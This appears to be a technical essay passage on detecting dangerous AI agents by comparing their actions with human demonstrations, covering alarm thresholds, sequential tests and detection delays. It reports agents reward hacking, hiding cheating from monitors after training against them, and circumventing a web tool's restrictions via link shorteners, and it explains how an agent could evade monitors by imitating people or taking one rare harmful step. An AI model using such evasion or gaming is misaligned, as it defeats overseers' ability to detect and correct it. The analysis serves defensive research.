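A second check can help a lot if it uses different information. Suppose a reviewer examines every alarm from the surgical monitor and upholds 90% of the real ones and 10% of the false ones. With one failure in 1,000 runs, 3.7% of the monitor's alarms are real. Among the alarms the reviewer upholds, the share rises to 26%, provided the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the monitor's. The gain is smaller if the same strange but harmless scenes mislead both.

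In chess, the full test plays this role. Screening results are available within an hour of the games, while the full test takes hours of computing per game. Regan reports that players with suspicious screening scores often fall within the normal range on the full test, because their positions were easier than average.

Results for robots are more modest. Rolland and colleagues' monitor has a 25.2% false positive rate even with a second check by a vision-language model. At a base rate of 1%, that means 29 false alarms for every real one. The second check also takes a lot of computation, so frequent alarms would slow the system down.

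### Separate thresholds

FIDE's different thresholds for online and in-person games follow the base rate. It is sensible for other monitors to do the same and require less evidence for an alarm where danger is more common.

Thresholds can also follow the normal variation in scores. Rolland and colleagues tested one threshold that changed only with the stage of the task and another that also differed between parts of the image. The second was clearly better for soldering, where anomalies appear in a small area. Across their ten more varied tasks, it improved balanced accuracy slightly, but a measure that adjusts for the mix of normal and abnormal images fell by 0.17 percentage points.

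Each extra setting needs its own calibration runs, and a new setting has none. Splitting the data by setting also can't correct for an agent that is better than people in every setting.

### Responses cheaper than a shutdown

Whether false alarms matter depends on the response to them. If a fraction $P$ of alarms is real, a response is worthwhile when the harm it causes is less than $P$ times the harm it would prevent in a real case. At 3.3%, the response can cause up to about a thirtieth of the harm it would prevent. Stopping an operation halfway through might well exceed that limit, while asking the surgeon to look at the screen almost certainly wouldn't.

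*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* makes a similar point about computer security. Acting on every signal is costly because so many are false, but ignoring them all makes the detector useless. The paper proposes policies based on waiting times instead.

Chess arbiters have a graded set of responses to high screening scores. If a score at a small event is three standard deviations above expectation, Regan advises them to pay more attention to the player and the spectators, but not to be alarmed. If someone has complained, a score more than two standard deviations above expectation may justify investigating further. At four standard deviations, arbiters can request the full test if the player is among the leaders.

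For agents, the household robot described earlier gives the most direct comparison. Warning the robot prevented most of the unsafe runs and reduced the number of completed tasks much less than stopping it did. Xu and colleagues also describe an earlier robot planner that uses conformal prediction to find the set of plausible next actions and asks a person when the choice is ambiguous.

Asking a person takes little time only if alarms are rare. At a false positive rate of 5% per run and five minutes per alarm, someone would spend more than four hours on false alarms for every 1,000 good runs. In traffic there is no time to ask, and slowing down unexpectedly is also risky.

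## Can a dangerous agent still look human?

Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms lets more dangerous runs through, but some would get through at any usable threshold because they diverge from the human demonstrations as little as a careful person's work does. This may happen because people do the same harmful thing, ordinary steps add up to a harmful result, training favoured behaviour that the monitor passes, or a capable agent is imitating people on purpose.

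### Four ways to get a low score

If the people in the demonstrations sometimes speed, an agent that copies them perfectly speeds just as often and has zero divergence from them. Developers can remove the speeding from the demonstrations, but only after someone has recognised it as dangerous. The main attraction of the signal was that it didn't require anyone to identify dangers like this.

Steps that are harmless separately can also cause harm together. Suppose a pharmacy's agent gives one patient in 20 a blood thinner and one in 20 a painkiller that is dangerous to combine with it. Each prescription has an unremarkable surprise of 3.0 nats. A pharmacist would almost never give both to one patient, but a reference policy can't account for this if its only input is the current prescription. If its input also includes the patient's history, it should give the second drug a very low probability.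 In the traffic simulator of Pan and colleagues, the harm came from a car standing still on a ramp, which the mean distance from the trusted policy detected barely better than chance.

Training can produce a low score without the agent intending it. If developers reward low scores, training strengthens whatever lowers them, which may be better behaviour or bad behaviour that the monitor doesn't measure.

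A capable agent might also act like a person because it expects to be watched. Language models first learn by imitating human writing, which gives them a good idea of what people would do. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes an experiment in which researchers changed the internal activity that a model shows when it recognises a test, and the rate of misbehaviour rose by up to 20 percentage points. This suggests that some models behave better partly because they recognise that they are being tested, though it doesn't show that they are planning a disguise. Wang and colleagues also caution that the best-known demonstrations of models working against their overseers use stylised scenarios.

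### How quickly a test can detect a small departure

Even when a dangerous agent does depart from human behaviour, there is a limit on how quickly any monitor can notice. The best case is a monitor that knows both the agent's probability $p$ and the human probability $q$ for every action. After $n$ steps, it multiplies the likelihood ratios together:

$$L_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p(a_t)}{q(a_t)}$$

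The monitor raises an alarm when $L_n$ reaches 1,000. If a person is in control, each ratio averages $\sum_a q(a)\,\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}=1$, so the average of their product $L_n$ stays at 1. Because $L_n$ is also never negative, it reaches 1,000 in at most one in 1,000 such runs, even if the monitor checks after every step and the run never ends. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) uses this test to check whether a player in a game is following a given policy.

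If the agent is in control and departs by 0.01 nats per step, the logarithm of $L_n$ rises by that much per step on average, as described earlier. Reaching the threshold then takes

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{0.01}\approx 690\ \text{steps}$$

The true average is slightly higher, because the last step usually overshoots the threshold. Gauthier and colleagues prove that the overshoot adds at most $C/0.01$ steps, where $C$ is the size of the largest log-ratio for a single action.

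No other test would be faster on average at the same error rates. *Beyond First-order Asymptotics in Sequential Mean Testing* (2026) credits this result to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose version of the test also has a lower threshold for deciding that nothing is wrong. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) explains that comparing the likelihood ratio with a threshold also misses the fewest cases at a given false positive rate when the number of steps is fixed. If agents depart from the human demonstrations through many small differences, a monitor with a false positive rate of one in 1,000 can catch at most about 5% of them within 100 steps, 26% within 300 and 73% within 690.

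In the earlier amber light example, people accelerate 1% of the time. An agent that accelerates 2.7% of the time, and brakes correspondingly less often, diverges from human behavior by 0.01 nats per light. The test takes between 690 and 790 lights on average to flag it. By light 690, the agent has accelerated about 19 times, compared with about 7 for a person.

A subtler agent can do more damage before the test detects it. If the agent accelerates at 1.85% of lights, which halves the excess over the human rate, the test needs about 2,400 lights. By then the agent has accelerated about 20 more times than a person would have, compared with about 12 for the first agent. Gauthier and colleagues found a similar pattern in a simulated football game on a small grid, where halving the departure made detection take about four times as long.

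These figures are optimistic, partly because an outside monitor doesn't know the agent's policy and has to average over many candidates. In a second game, Gauthier and colleagues found that this averaging preserved the relationship between the size of a departure and the detection time. Detection also takes longer when the monitor watches more agents. To keep the chance of any false alarm at one in 1,000 across 1,000 agents, the threshold has to rise to a million, and detection then takes about 1,380 steps.

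An agent may also behave normally for a long time and then change. A monitor could start a new test at every step and divide its allowed chance of a false alarm among, for example, a million possible starting points. That would raise the average detection delay after the change to about 2,070 steps. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) proves that if a detector limits the chance of a false alarm over its whole lifetime, its average delay must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the time before the change.

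Two competent people probably differ by more than 0.01 nats per step, so over 690 steps a monitor could easily flag a harmless difference in style as dangerous.

### When the departure comes all at once

An agent could also act exactly like a person for 689 steps and then take an action that people take one time in 1,000. Its average departure over the 690 steps would again be 0.01 nats per step. The ratios for the human-like steps are all 1, so those steps provide no evidence, however many there are. The last step raises $L$ from 1 to 1,000 and sets off the alarm. The alarm comes in time only if the monitor checks the action before the agent carries it out.

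If people commit a harmful act once in 50 times, $L$ reaches only 50. A monitor that always flagged the act would also flag 2% of people in the same situation. A strict alarm can therefore miss a single harmful act because people do it too often.

The test does limit what an undetected agent can do. Suppose the monitor has access to the agent's own probabilities and blocks any action that would take the ratio $L$ to 1,000. $L$ then stays below 1,000 in every run that doesn't set off the alarm, which works like the cap on whole runs described earlier. If the model of people is accurate, even an agent that imitates them on purpose can't make very rare disasters common without setting off the alarm. But an agent with harmless habits of its own would set it off constantly.

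### People judging agents in a video game

Two studies tested whether human judges can tell an agent from a person by watching a character run to a target in a commercial combat game. In the later study, *Navigates Like Me* (Milani, Juliani and colleagues, 2023), each judge watched six pairs of videos. In each pair, a person controlled the character in one video and an AI agent controlled it in the other. The judges decided which character moved more like a human would in the real world.

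When judges compared a person with either of two older agents, the typical judge picked the person in five of six pairs. Milani and colleagues then built a third agent. They penalised it for sudden camera turns, hitting walls and moving slowly, and allowed it to turn by smaller angles. With this agent, the typical judge picked the person in three of six pairs, no better than guessing. Skill doesn't explain the difference, because all three agents were about equally good at reaching the target.

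The judges' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were about as unsure when judging the new agent as when judging one of the older agents, which they usually told apart from people. Experience with video games didn't predict accuracy either.

The judges mostly mentioned smooth movement, responsiveness to the surroundings and a clear sense of direction. One judge thought a brief bump into a wall was a sign of a person who had looked away. Some human-like behavior is therefore careless, which would be undesirable in a surgical robot.

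This test does not measure an agent's aims. The researchers chose the target, and the judges assessed only how the character got there. If the target had been somewhere the agent was forbidden to go, its running would presumably have looked just as human.

The earlier study, *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)* (Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues, 2021), trained neural networks to replace the judges. The best networks were good at telling people from agents, but predicting finer degrees of human-likeness remained unsolved. The researchers wanted an automatic judge partly so that developers could use it to train more human-like agents. That makes sense for a game, but using a safety monitor this way would train the agent to pass the monitor's checks.

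### What happens when developers train against a monitor

Pan and colleagues suggested in 2022 that developers could include an anomaly detector in training to remove unwanted behaviour. They added that such detectors "need to be adversarially robust" because the agent would be optimized against them.

Later research supports the warning, but most of it studies monitors that read a language model's written reasoning or internal activity, so it applies to comparisons with people only by analogy. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, Baker and colleagues found in 2025 that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that saw only its actions. When they made the monitor part of training, agents could learn to hide their intent and keep cheating.

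Zhou and Tao (2026), in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control*, trained a small language model on programming problems. The model could see one test of its program but not the others. They counted an answer as cheating if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one. Two of their monitors estimated how early in its reasoning the model settled on its answer, since a cheating answer is available almost immediately. Before training, these monitors had AUROCs of 75% and 73%.

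Zhou and Tao trained the model three times against each monitor, changing only the random seed:

| Monitor and run | Median monitor score | Answers that cheated | Answers that passed every test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five checkpoints, run 1 | 0 | 15.6% | 42.2% |
| Five checkpoints, run 2 | 0 | 93.8% | 0.8% |
| Five checkpoints, run 3 | 0 | 88.3% | 3.1% |
| One checkpoint, run 1 | 0 | 93.0% | 0.8% |
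| One checkpoint, run 2 | 0 | 13.3% | 30.5% |
| One checkpoint, run 3 | 0 | 9.4% | 34.4% |

A score of zero meant "nothing suspicious" in all six runs, yet the model cheated on most answers in three of them. Among the three runs that used the single checkpoint, the one with the most cheating had the lowest average score. A model trained without a monitor cheated on 98.4% of answers, so training against the monitors may have helped in the other three runs, but three runs per monitor are too few to estimate how often such training helps.

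A third monitor, which read the model's internal activity, also stayed near zero while the model cheated on at least 95% of answers in every run. Zhou and Tao attribute this failure to a mismatch between where they had tested the monitor and where they used it in training, rather than to the model learning to evade it.

Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), whose setup Zhou and Tao adapted, found that training against a monitor could produce honest models when the detector penalty and the KL penalty were both strong enough. Zhou and Tao used a very weak KL penalty, a setting in which cheating is common.

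Developers can also undo some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) started with a model trained to cheat while hiding it from a monitor of its reasoning. After further training, the share of truly correct programs rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. A monitor that read just the reasoning then caught only 37.4% of the remaining cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other answers. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) rewarded reasoning that carried more information about the final answer, and this generally made monitors more accurate.

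The closest evidence about divergence itself is probably the simulated teacher that used most of its KL budget early and then stayed silent, which added almost no further KL divergence.

### Keeping the signal out of training

One response is to use the monitor only for evaluation, not for training. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) gives an example in which 10% of training methods produce an aligned AI, one with the aims its developers intended. A test passes 90% of aligned AIs and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 100 AIs, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned ones pass, so an AI that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains each AI to pass, MacDermott thinks the chance is probably still about 10%, because training may only make misalignment undetectable.

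The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% is a judgement about how training works. In this example, the developer would have to train five or six AIs on average before one passes, which is expensive for a large model. The benefit is also small if good methods are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of methods work and aligned AIs are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass, the chance that a passing AI is aligned is just 2%. A commenter adds that the methods may succeed or fail together, which would make trying another one less useful.

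Repeated evaluation also puts some selection pressure on the signal if developers keep adjusting their methods until it raises no alarm. MacDermott argues that this pressure is much weaker than the pressure from training on the signal directly.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* agrees that signals are much more useful for evaluation if developers don't train on them. But it tentatively favours training on some, because all alignment training relies on imperfect measures of good behaviour, and a few results suggest that training on sufficiently strong and varied measures may be safe. Developers then have to decide which signals to hold back for evaluation. Many already train on divergence from people, by using a KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference policy. A second reference policy built from different demonstrations could still serve as a check, but it may share the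 first one's mistakes.

Keeping the divergence signal out of training mainly addresses the risk that the agent learns to evade the monitor. It doesn't address harmful behavior in the demonstrations themselves, and an agent that deliberately imitates people may be able to evade the monitor without having trained against it.

### Checks that ignore human-likeness

In Zhou and Tao's experiment, only the hidden tests distinguished the runs with little cheating from those with a lot. An outcome check like this works no matter how human the agent looks, but someone has to define a good outcome, and a bad program can still pass a few tests. Some outcomes, such as a patient's reaction to two drugs, also come too late to prevent harm.

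Permission checks can act earlier. An agent without access to a payment system can't make a payment, even one that would look ordinary. Claude models have used link shorteners to get around a web tool's restrictions, which shows that the limits have to be enforced outside the agent's control. The limits also have to cover combinations of actions, since a pharmacy's agent may need permission to dispense each of two drugs, but not both to the same patient.

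A monitor can also read an agent's written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. People rarely write down their thoughts as they work, so there is little human data to compare the reasoning with, and a monitor has to look for signs of bad intent directly. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* describes this struggle as reassuring because it makes it harder for models to deliberately disguise their reasoning. The company still uses reasoning monitors alongside safety training, behavioural tests and reviews of agents' code.

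### Comparing longer histories

With a longer history, a monitor can detect that one patient received both drugs or that a car has spent most of its run on a ramp. That history can combine records from many agents. If 1,000 copies of an agent each depart from the human demonstrations by 0.01 nats per step, a monitor that adds up their evidence gains about 10 nats each time they all take a step. It could flag their shared policy almost immediately, while it would need about 690 steps from a single copy.

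Pooling the copies' histories works only if the copies behave independently and the reference policy is very accurate, because pooling also adds up the policy's errors and any harmless habits the copies share. If every copy acts exactly like a person until a rare opportunity arises, their combined history contains no evidence until one of them takes it. So the monitor also has to keep scoring single steps, with a limit strict enough to stop the act before the agent carries it out.
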